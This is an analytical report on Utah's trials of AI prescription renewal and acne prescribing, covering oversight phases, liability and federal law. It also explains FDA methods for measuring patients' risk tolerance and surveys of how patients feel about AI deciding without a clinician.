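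At that point neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. These results are encouraging, but physicians were approving every prescription, so they are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the AI office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

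State officials said that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), which adds that critics objected to the lack of peer review. The figure probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent care visits, which Doctronic cited in its proposal. In that study, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its main diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care mostly involves new, short-term problems, so the study is weak evidence about renewing long-term drugs, and the trial's own agreement rate of 91% is more relevant.

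The company may create a problem if it tries to reduce escalations. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), an economics blog post that calls the results "very reasonable", quotes the state's data sheet, which describes caution as welcome in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the AI to approve more requests. If an adjustment let through eight of the nine requests that the AI escalated too cautiously and three of the 19 that it was right to escalate, the AI would renew 83 prescriptions. Physicians would not support about five of them (6%), compared with two of 72 (about 3%) before the change.

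### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board, whose members are mostly doctors, advises the state on medical licensing, but it learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. It warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

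The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the trial already met the usual standard of care. It added that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the trial if safety was poor. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained that 11 of the 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

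The state's answer is reasonable for phase 1 but does not address the later phases, when a patient could receive a drug before any physician has considered the request. The American College of Physicians (ACP) came closer to addressing that problem when it urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. This position would allow phase 1 to continue while researchers collected the evidence.

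The board's case also depends on doctors reconsidering the treatment at each ordinary renewal. If many doctors approve the request without doing so, the AI's questions could be an improvement. Neither side produced good data on how carefully doctors review renewals.

The AI office and the board later set up a joint working group, and the office now shows the group new proposals before approving them.

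### Renewing a drug without the medical record

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a more detailed assessment of one of the trial's weaknesses. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's medical record before the AI renews a drug.

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes, and her kidneys have become much weaker since her last prescription. Surescripts still shows the old dose, and she feels well. She could truthfully tell the AI that she had a blood test last month without knowing that the result was abnormal. The AI might then renew the metformin when a doctor who could see her medical record would reduce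 or stop it.

The AI office replied that many ordinary renewals also rely on limited information. A Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. In clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little time for each, although the office acknowledged that national data on this were scarce.

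It also recognised that the comparison has limits, because emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know the patient personally. Past records are most useful in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. The comparison is weaker still because an emergency refill is a stopgap for patients who can't reach their prescriber, whereas renewals by AI could replace contact with the prescriber for months.

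The memorandum sets out three options.

| Option | Before renewing a drug, Doctronic would have to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | Obtain the record, or hold a free video visit with the patient | Excludes patients who can't provide a record and don't want a visit |
| B | Recommend sharing the record or having a free visit, and note the reason if the patient declines | Patients can still get a renewal with neither |
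| C | Do nothing new | Leaves the missing information as it is |

The AI office recommended option B. Its main concern about option A was access, since an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But option A would not exclude all of those people, because they could have the free video visit instead. Before rejecting option A, the state could have tested how many patients would refuse the visit.

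The other argument for option B was that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory tests. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, whose examples of useful records include kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant. All three kinds of drug are on Doctronic's list. The memorandum also proposes that the AI not renew certain drugs without recent laboratory results.

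| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new medicines and planned surgery before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes; require recent laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and physician review twice a year |
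| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at 60 days and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

These changes would restore much of the clinical contact the board wanted, but only for the drugs where a mistake is most dangerous, which seems better than treating all 190 drugs alike. By late October 2026 the state had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Its published list of contract changes did not include the other safeguards.

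The missing record is a weaker objection for patients who would otherwise go without treatment. If the AI is right in 97% of the renewals it recommends, the break-even model favours automation for these patients as long as the harm from a wrong renewal is less than about 32 times the benefit of a right one. At 91%, the limit is about 10 times. Patients whose own doctor would renew the drug the next day gain only a little convenience, so even a small added risk could outweigh it. The five-month results do not show how many patients were in each group.

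The AI office and Doctronic both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost. AI renewals can't help people who forget their tablets, stop because of side effects or can't afford the drug, so the possible benefit is much smaller than the estimate suggests.

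### Who is responsible for a harmful renewal

The same memorandum objects to Doctronic's terms of service. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of the customer's fees. If a court enforced that limit, a patient who paid $4 to renew a blood thinner prescription and then had a serious bleed might have recovered no more than $200.

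The AI office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause, stop denying the doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and exempt these renewals from the damages limit. It reasoned that the company was exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors can face malpractice claims. The terms also conflicted with Doctronic's statement in January, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that its malpractice insurance held the AI to the same standard as a physician.

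Doctronic's agreement with the state leaves patients free to sue. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, companies in these trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

Each prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the state describes as accountable for it. But under Doctronic's agreement, the state will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose name is on the AI's renewals but who has no direct contact with the patient. A harmed patient could still sue, but the physician would face little risk of discipline for relying on the AI. In the later phases, the physician could have little incentive to check the AI's work, so the company's liability becomes more important.

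### First-time prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's trial lets AI choose a new treatment for a patient's acne. The patient photographs their face from five angles and enters their medical history. The app scores the acne, selects a drug and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Nolla began offering the service to patients in Utah on 5 October 2026.

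The AI has to judge the patient's condition as well as select the treatment, so it can make more kinds of mistakes than a renewal system. The state has compensated by allowing only low-risk drugs. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the trial covers eight skin treatments, such as creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. It can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects.

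Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review them afterwards each week. After that, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the medical licensing board oversees the reviews. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and would return the whole system to full physician review.

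To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, with no missed "hard stops", which are cases that the app should have blocked or escalated. Whether an AI meets the first threshold can depend on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's AI scored 91% on the first physician's opinion and 97% on the more generous count, so only the second would have met the threshold. With 100 patients, an observed rate of 95% is also compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%.

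The second threshold is easy to meet if few unsuitable patients use the app. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the app catches all ten, it could still miss as many as a quarter of such cases in the long run. Nolla could test this more quickly by creating several hundred fictional patients, some of them pregnant or with severe acne, and checking that the app blocks each one it should.

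The app costs about $5 a month, while a typical visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay. Custom-mixed medicines cost about another $50 a month. A mistake by the AI may be less dangerous for Nolla's patients than for Doctronic's, but waiting for a doctor would also do less harm to many of them.

### August AI and other trials

The state announced another renewal trial, by August AI, on the same day as Nolla's. August AI's system, like Doctronic's, checks Surescripts and can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is for adults with stable long-term conditions, and it can't start a drug, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances. It also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Licensed prescribers initially review every refill in advance, and they can switch to reviewing refills afterwards only with written approval from the state.

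Legion Health already had an agreement to refill psychiatric drugs. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) also reports on Expect Fitness, whose AI plans exercises for pelvic floor problems and does not prescribe drugs. Utah has signed further agreements with its two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). A health system could give the AI access to its patients' records, which would help with the problem the May memorandum described.

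### Whether federal law allows it

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

The disagreement is partly about whether this software is a medical device. If it is, it would normally need the FDA's permission, as IDx-DR did, although that also depends on the federal definition of decision support. In January the FDA declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel at the FDA, thought the agency might defer to the state, as it had with medical marijuana, or later require the company to comply. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said the state would handle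 matters within its own authority and let the FDA decide its position.

Federal law also allows only licensed practitioners to prescribe certain drugs, and Holland & Knight points out that a state can't waive this requirement. To meet it, Utah relies on the physician whose name is on each prescription. This is convincing while a physician approves every request, but weaker once the AI sends prescriptions by itself, because the physician may have approved only the general rules the AI follows.

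The FDA's decision not to act does not make the trials lawful, and the agency could reverse it. Federal review would have required different evidence. The makers of IDx-DR had to meet accuracy targets before they could sell it, whereas Utah's companies can collect their evidence while treating patients, with physicians checking the early prescriptions.

### The trials at the end of 2026

Doctronic's original 12 months ended in October 2026. The law allows extensions, but they are not automatic. In late October the AI office said it still had to decide whether the programme would continue. HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme despite the licensing board's protest, but did not mention an extension. It is therefore unclear whether Doctronic could still issue renewals in December.

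Nolla's agreement with the state runs for a year from October 2026, so it covers December unless either side ends it early. The state could renew it for two more years. August AI also received its authorisation in October. Accounts from early November describe both companies' plans for reducing physician review, but give no results and do not report that either company had moved beyond its first stage.

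## How regulators measure the risk patients will accept

Utah's officials and its licensing board disagreed about how much risk automatic prescribing may carry. The FDA has a method for asking patients that kind of question, which it developed in a survey about weight-loss devices. Martin Ho of the FDA and colleagues published the survey in January 2015. That month the agency approved a weight-loss implant that had missed both of its main effectiveness targets, citing the survey as one of its reasons.

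### Why the FDA ran the survey, and who answered

Until then, the FDA had heard patients' views on these devices mostly from testimony at public meetings, advocacy groups and individual consumers. Its request for permission to run the survey, *Patient Risk Tolerance Survey for Weight-Reduction Devices Supporting Statement Part A*, described this evidence as anecdotal and hard to generalise. Companies were also developing devices with new combinations of benefit and risk, and the agency knew of no study of how much risk people with obesity would accept from them. It budgeted about $250,000 for a contractor, RTI Health Solutions, and about $52,000 for its own staff's time. Before the survey began, some physicians and patient advocates urged caution in applying its results, according to The Gray Sheet's *Obesity Devices* (2012).

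The respondents were 540 US adults with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30. They belonged to an online panel that recruits from randomly chosen postal addresses and lends a computer to households without one. This method is much better than surveying volunteers, although it reached only people who could read English and were willing to answer. Many respondents would not have qualified for the implant that the FDA later approved, which is for people with an index of at least 35.

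### What respondents chose between

The FDA used a choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between options with different features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to them. People asked directly what risk of death they would accept tend to guess. Choosing between two devices is closer to a decision they might really face.

The table lists the eight features and their levels as they appeared in FDA's *Survey Screen Shots*, filed in 2012. The last two columns show one pair from that design.

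| Feature | Levels | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of body weight | 20% | 30% |
| How long the loss lasts | 6 months, 1 year or 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Drugs for a related illness, such as diabetes | No change, half the dose, or no more need for them | No change | Half the dose |
| Chance of dying from getting the device | From 0% to 10% or 15% | 0% | 1% |
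| How long side effects limit daily life | Not at all, 1 month, 1 year or 5 years | Not at all | 1 month |
| Chance of a hospital stay for side effects | None, 5% or 20% without surgery, or 5% with surgery | None | 20% without surgery |
| Operation | Endoscopic, keyhole or open | Keyhole | Endoscopic |
| Diet rule | Tiny portions, 4 hours between meals, or no sweets and hard-to-digest foods | No sweets or hard-to-digest foods | 4 hours between meals |

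A person who weighed 250 pounds would see a weight loss of 50 pounds for device A and 75 pounds for device B. If she chose B, she might have wanted the extra 25 pounds, the lower drug dose or the simpler operation, and the researchers couldn't tell which from a single answer. They therefore needed many pairs with different combinations of features. The design had 120 pairs, according to FDA's *Patient Risk Tolerance Survey for Weight-Reduction Devices* (2012). Each person answered only eight, in random order, because people tire and begin to answer carelessly.

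### From choices to a maximum acceptable risk

A statistical model then finds the set of weights that best predicts the choices. Attractive features have positive weights and unattractive ones have negative weights. Adding up the weights gives each device a score, *V*, and in the simplest version of the model the chance that a person chooses B over A is:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*B − *V*A))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The FDA's contractor planned to use a more flexible version that lets the weights differ from person to person.

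The maximum acceptable risk is the added risk whose negative weight exactly cancels the weight of the benefit. If every percentage point of risk counts equally, the formula is linear:

maximum acceptable risk = weight of the benefit ÷ absolute weight of one unit of risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing an extra 10% of body weight has a preference weight of 0.6, and that each added percentage point in the chance of death has a preference weight of −0.3. The maximum acceptable risk for that weight loss is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2 percentage points. The next table uses the same preference weights for a device that offers the extra weight loss at different risks.

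| Added chance of death | Difference in score | Predicted share who choose the device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 point | 0.3 | 57% |
| 2 points | 0 | 50% |
| 4 points | −0.6 | 35% |

At the "maximum acceptable" risk, the model predicts that half of the choices will reject the device. The term can mislead readers into thinking that patients in general have agreed to that level of risk.

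The same weights can be used to calculate the smallest benefit patients would accept for a given risk. Each 1% of body weight lost is worth 0.06, so a device with a 1-point risk of death has to deliver at least 5% more weight loss. The FDA's study produced a tool that calculates both the highest risk of death patients would accept for a given weight loss and the lowest weight loss they would accept for a given set of risks. In the published example, a risk-tolerant patient would need a weight loss of about 10% lasting five years to accept a 0.01% chance of death.

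The linear formula can mislead if the first small risk matters more to people than later increases. Suppose that raising the risk from 0% to 1% lowers an option's value to patients by 0.5, and each of the next two points lowers it by 0.2. Three points still lower the value by 0.9, but the benefit of 0.6 now offsets only 1.5 points of risk instead of 2. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating a separate weight for each level of risk shown and interpolating between them.

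### The threshold technique

The threshold technique is simpler because it measures each person's limit directly. The researcher describes two options, asks which one the person prefers, and then changes one feature until the person switches.

For example, a patient might choose between a diet that removes 10% of her weight and a device that removes 20% but carries a 1% chance of death. (These numbers are also invented.) She picks the device, so the interviewer raises the risk to 4%, and she switches to the diet. She goes back to the device at 2% and refuses it again at 3%, so her maximum acceptable risk is between 2% and 3%.

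This method needs fewer respondents and no model of their choices. It gives a limit for each person, so a regulator can see how many would accept a particular risk. But it covers only one trade-off at a time, so a regulator that wanted to know how patients weigh death against years of side effects would need another series of questions. The starting number can also influence the answers, so that people who start at 10% end up with higher limits than people who start at 0.1%. Researchers can check for this by varying the starting number between people.

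### How the survey entered an approval

The Maestro implant is meant to reduce hunger by sending electrical pulses to the vagus nerve, which carries signals between the stomach and the brain. Its main trial randomised 239 people to a working device or a sham, and everyone also had counselling on diet and exercise. The trial measured how much excess weight they lost, meaning weight above a body mass index of 25. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA's summary, gives the results after one year.

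| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the sham group in excess weight lost | Clearly more than 10 points | 8.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 13.9) |
| Patients who lost at least 20% of excess weight | 55% | 52.5% |
| Patients who lost at least 25% of excess weight | 45% | 38.3% |
| Patients with serious harm from the device or its implantation | Below 15% | 3.7% |

Counting complications of the surgery in general, such as severe nausea, raises the last figure to 8.6%, which still met the target. Nobody died.

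The FDA approved the device in January 2015, citing the trial, the support of its expert panel and the preference survey. The Hospitalist reported the agency as saying the survey showed that "a group of patients would accept risks associated with this surgically implanted device". RTI International, the parent organisation of the survey's contractor, describes this in *Patient preferences considered* as the first time that a patient preference study affected the approval of a new device.

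It is hard to tell how much the survey mattered. *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity*, in Nutrition Insight, reports that the 18-month results had also impressed the panel. By then the sham group had regained weight and the gap had grown to 13.5 points. Managed Care, a trade magazine that found the one-year results unimpressive, partly attributes the approval to this regain. The 18-month figures are weaker evidence than they look, because only 72% of the device group and 55% of the sham group were still in the study.

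The decision was close, according to a rough calculation that is not the FDA's own. At the trial's average body mass index of 40.9, excess weight was about 39% of body weight. Patients with the working device therefore lost about 9.5% of their body weight in a year, and those with the sham about 6.2%. The first figure is near the 10% loss for which a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of death, but only if the loss lasted five years. For someone who could have the counselling without the operation, the operation might add only the difference, about 3% of body weight.

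The actual risk of death is also uncertain. Even with no deaths among 233 people who received an implant, the true rate could be as high as about 1.3%, more than a hundred times the risk in the published example. Regulators can use a survey to establish what risk patients would accept, but they still need a trial or other evidence large enough to show that the device's risk is below that level.

### Where the answers can mislead

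People find small probabilities hard to compare. Chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 may both seem like "almost never". The lowest nonzero risk of death in the filed design was 1%. If the final survey kept that level, the tool's figure for a 0.01% risk depends on an assumption about how people's feelings change between 0% and 1%, because no question covered the risks in between. The design also describes 3% as 20 deaths in 1,000 instead of 30, an error that would have confused careful readers if it stayed in the final survey.

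The usual remedies are to draw the risk as a grid of figures, keep the same denominator throughout, and test understanding before the real questions begin. In *Medical Device Decision Analysis* (2012), the contractor's researchers, Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber, report on nine trial interviews using such grids. Everyone who answered the test question got it right, but this is only mildly reassuring because four of the nine had attended graduate school. The FDA has continued to work on this problem, and its *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* lists a June 2024 study on formats that improve comprehension.

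Framing can change people's answers even when they understand the numbers. "One patient in 100 dies" may seem worse than "99 in 100 survive". People may also judge a risk by its place in the range shown, so 5% may seem high when it is near the top and moderate when other devices carry 15%. To allow a check on this in the FDA's design, some respondents were randomly assigned top risks of 5% and 10%, and others 8% and 15%. If both groups put about the same weight on each percentage point, they were probably responding to the numbers themselves.

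The risk people will accept also depends on what they compare it with. Some interviewees would have accepted a higher risk of death than any they were offered, because they thought that staying at their current weight could also kill them. The researchers responded by raising the top risk to 10%, though they considered 2% the highest clinically relevant level. A survey about a new treatment should therefore state the danger of going without it, or people will use their own estimates.

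People who choose a risky device in a survey don't have to undergo the operation, so their answers may differ from the choices they would make in practice. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that nearly everyone they interviewed expected to do better than the average patient. Someone shown a weight loss of 60 pounds might therefore weigh the risk against a loss of 80, which would make people seem more willing to take risks than they are. The researchers reworded the benefits as average results for "people like you" and asked respondents how much weight they expected to lose so they could adjust for this optimism.

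A stronger remedy is to compare survey answers with real decisions. The FDA planned for about a third of its respondents to have already had a weight-loss procedure. These respondents know what a procedure is like, but they also chose one and survived it, so they may differ from other patients. Patients who built their own insulin systems also made a real choice, though they were unusual in other ways.

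Longer surveys make all these problems worse. The first draft of the survey had 11 features, and most interviewees could not finish it in the time available. They ignored or misremembered some of the features. After the researchers cut three, everyone finished, and people paid closer attention to the remaining eight.

### Averages that describe nobody

The average from such a survey can be misleading. Suppose, in another invented example, that 70 of 100 patients would accept at most a 0.5% chance of death for some benefit, while the other 30 would accept up to 5%. The average maximum acceptable risk is 1.85%, which is not any patient's actual limit. Judged by that average, a treatment with a 1% risk would be acceptable, although 70 of the patients would refuse it, and one with a 3% risk would be unacceptable, although 30 would accept it.

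Patients can differ in what matters most to them. Healio (2018) reported that in a choice experiment about weight-loss surgery with 815 people, 38.3% cared mainly about how much weight they would lose, 31.4% cared mainly about cost, and 30.3% weighed the different features more evenly. Studies can account for these differences by identifying such groups and reporting how many people would accept each level of risk.

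The FDA followed this approach with the Maestro implant, citing "a group of patients" rather than the average patient. A willing minority is a reasonable basis for approving an implant, since people who dislike the risk can decline it. It is a much weaker basis for approving an automatic system that a hospital applies to every patient on a ward, because the cautious majority would have to bear the same risk.

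### The FDA's current guidance

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, in final form on 30 March 2026. It replaces guidance from August 2016. The FDA uses "patient preference information" to mean evidence of how desirable or acceptable patients find the different options or outcomes of care. This evidence can come from interviews as well as from surveys with numerical results.

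Companies do not have to submit evidence on patient preferences, and the FDA can reach a decision without it, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *FDA Presses Forward on Incorporating Patient Preferences in Device Decision Making* (2026). The 2016 version of the FDA's guidance dealt mainly with the final decision on whether to approve a device. The new version covers a device's whole life, as Gebben explains in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, a talk for the agency's training site. For instance, a company could ask patients which outcomes a trial should measure, or how they view a risk that appears after the device is on sale. The new version also adds an appendix on methods of analysis and more advice on designing a study that answers the regulator's question.

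Regulators have used such evidence only occasionally. When *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* was published, it had played a part in five completed FDA decisions on marketing devices. The article attributes the low number partly to uncertainty about how to design a suitable study and which method to choose, two of the gaps that the 2026 guidance is meant to fill. Researchers continue to produce studies for regulators. For example, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) used a choice experiment to inform the FDA about ways of attaching an artificial leg, reported in *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*. The European Medicines Agency has also endorsed a framework for preference studies, according to *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices*.

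The guidance has little influence on automation that the FDA does not review. Utah's prescribing trials have so far gone ahead without federal review, so the companies have had no application in which to include such evidence.

### A study of automation

The same method could measure the risk patients would accept from automatic prescription renewals. People who take a drug for years would each choose between two renewal services. The levels below are suggestions.

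| Feature | Levels to vary |
|---|---|
| Clinician review | A doctor approves every renewal first, checks every renewal within a week, checks one in ten, or checks none |
| Wait for the medicine | Same day, 3 days or 2 weeks |
| Chance of running out of medicine during the year | 1%, 5% or 20% |
| Chance of a hospital stay because of a wrong renewal | 0, 1, 3 or 10 in 1,000 a year |
| Chance of milder harm, such as a week of dizziness | 1%, 3% or 10% a year |
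| Reaching a doctor on request | Within an hour, or the next day |

The FDA's contractor advised keeping a survey to six to eight features, and a study of this size needs at least 200 to 300 people. The researchers should recruit that many people who have a regular doctor and the same number who don't, because people without one have more to gain from automation.

The hardest part would be separating how much patients value clinician review from how much they value safety. People interviewed about weight-loss devices did not believe that a device could remove a lot of weight but barely improve their health. Respondents here may likewise not believe that a service without a doctor makes no more mistakes than one with a doctor. The survey would have to state that the chances of harm already account for any mistakes a doctor catches. The importance respondents give to review would then show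 how much they value it for other reasons, such as trust or having somebody to hold responsible.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that getting the medicine the same day instead of after two weeks has a weight of 0.8. Moving from a doctor's approval of every renewal to a check of one in ten has a weight of −0.5, and each extra hospital stay per 1,000 patients a year has a weight of −0.1. The faster service is then worth 0.3 overall, so the average patient would accept up to three extra hospital stays per 1,000 patients a year. If the loss of review had a weight of −0.9 instead, the service would be worth −0.1, and the average patient would accept it only if it caused at least one fewer hospital stay per 1,000 patients a year than the doctor's service.

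A maximum acceptable risk can also give the ratio of harm to benefit (*H*/*B*) in the break-even model. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of a harm in exchange for a guaranteed benefit treats the harm as ten times as bad as the benefit is good. With the earlier limit of 11.9, patients should therefore prefer automation if they would accept a risk above about 8.4% (1 ÷ 11.9) for that benefit. With the limit of 2.4, they would have to accept a risk above about 42%, which far fewer patients would be likely to do.

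Researchers have already run choice experiments about medical AI, some of which include questions about the doctor's role. The regulatory examples above concern implants, surgery and artificial limbs, and none gives a maximum acceptable risk for removing clinician review. A regulator or hospital that wanted that figure for a particular system would probably have to commission its own study.

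## What patients say about AI without a clinician

Most people want a doctor involved when AI makes a medical decision about them. It is harder to find out how much accuracy they would give up to keep the doctor. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) used a choice experiment to have 3,000 US adults weigh accuracy against a doctor's involvement.

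### A rash diagnosed by AI

Respondents imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, they went to a nearby medical facility, where a booth photographed the rash and AI gave an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of such visits, chose one visit from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. All the visits used AI and cost the same, but six other features varied at random.

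The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a visit, averaged over all versions of the other features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Added chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
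| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital group | No such certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | 7.8 |

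A clinician's presence (95% confidence interval 17.3 to 19.5) mattered more than any single form of official approval, and about as much as raising the AI's accuracy from below a general practitioner's to the same level. Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern, except that matching a general practitioner's accuracy raised trust more than a clinician's presence did.

Respondents knew whether a clinician would be present but not what the clinician would do. Some may have pictured a doctor checking the AI's diagnosis, and others a doctor examining the rash or explaining the treatment. They also did not know whether the AI's stated accuracy already allowed for mistakes that a clinician would catch. The 18.4 points therefore reflect both the wish for a safer diagnosis and the wish to see a person.

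### How much accuracy a clinician is worth

Adding the effects together gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The starting point is a visit with no clinician, no approvals and AI that is worse than a general practitioner.

| Visit | Total added points |
|---|---|
| AI worse than a general practitioner, with a clinician | 18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, alone | 19.1 |
| AI better than a specialist, alone | 32.5 |
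| AI as good as a general practitioner, with a clinician | 37.5 |
| AI better than a specialist, alone, with FDA approval | 43.6 |

On average, people would prefer a clinician using AI that performs at the level of a general practitioner to a much better AI alone, by 5 points. That lead means that in a direct choice between the two, about 55% would choose the clinician and 45% the better AI. If the better AI had FDA approval and the other AI did not, the majority would choose the better AI. A hospital that planned to remove the clinician could therefore persuade some reluctant patients by getting an outside body to endorse the system.

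These totals assume that the features do not affect one another. Bracic and colleagues caution that their averages do not describe particular combinations. People may care less about having a clinician when the AI is already excellent. If a clinician added 18 points when the AI was as good as a general practitioner, but only 8 when it was better than a specialist, slightly more people would choose the better AI alone.

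The experiment also didn't tell respondents the probability of harm. They had to guess whether "worse than a general practitioner" meant, for example, one extra mistake in 100 patients or one in five, so the results can't be used to estimate a maximum acceptable risk for removing the clinician. The stakes were moderate, and people might value a clinician much more if the AI were adjusting the dose of a blood thinner.

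### Who decides and who keeps watch

A German experiment gave a result more favourable to AI alone. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) showed 3,030 people short descriptions of AI in a city hospital and asked them to rate their support for its use on a seven-point scale. The descriptions varied in who made the decisions, how often the AI was wrong compared with doctors, what it cost, and whether anyone could follow and monitor its decisions.

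For diagnosis, support was 0.41 points lower when the AI decided alone than when doctors made the decisions with its help. Support was 0.70 points higher when the AI made fewer mistakes than doctors, compared with when it made as many. If these effects are additive, AI that decides alone but makes fewer mistakes than doctors would have about 0.3 points more support than AI that helps doctors and makes as many mistakes as they do.

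Support fell most, by 0.86 points, when nobody monitored the AI and doctors could not trace how it reached its decisions. With occasional monitoring of a partly traceable system, support was only 0.18 points lower than with constant monitoring of a fully traceable one. People may therefore accept automatic decisions more readily if somebody checks a sample of them afterwards, as Utah plans for AI prescribing. However, the experiment always changed monitoring and traceability together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

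The German respondents were judging a hospital's policy, while the Americans were choosing their own visit, which may partly explain the different results. Kühne and colleagues describe a Danish choice experiment with about 1,000 adults that again found the opposite. Respondents gave the most weight to doctors keeping final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, ahead of accuracy. Such rankings depend on the range of each feature. Accuracy will seem more important in a survey where it ranges from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist than in one where it varies only slightly.

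### Preferring a doctor but accepting a machine

The largest survey of patients, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Patients imagined AI about as accurate as doctors and chose who should make a diagnosis.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Share of patients |
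|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, doctors decide | 72.9% |
| Doctors and AI together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Patients had no reason to give up the doctor in this question, because the AI was no more accurate and a doctor involved no extra wait or cost. The 4.4% would prefer a machine even without a practical advantage.

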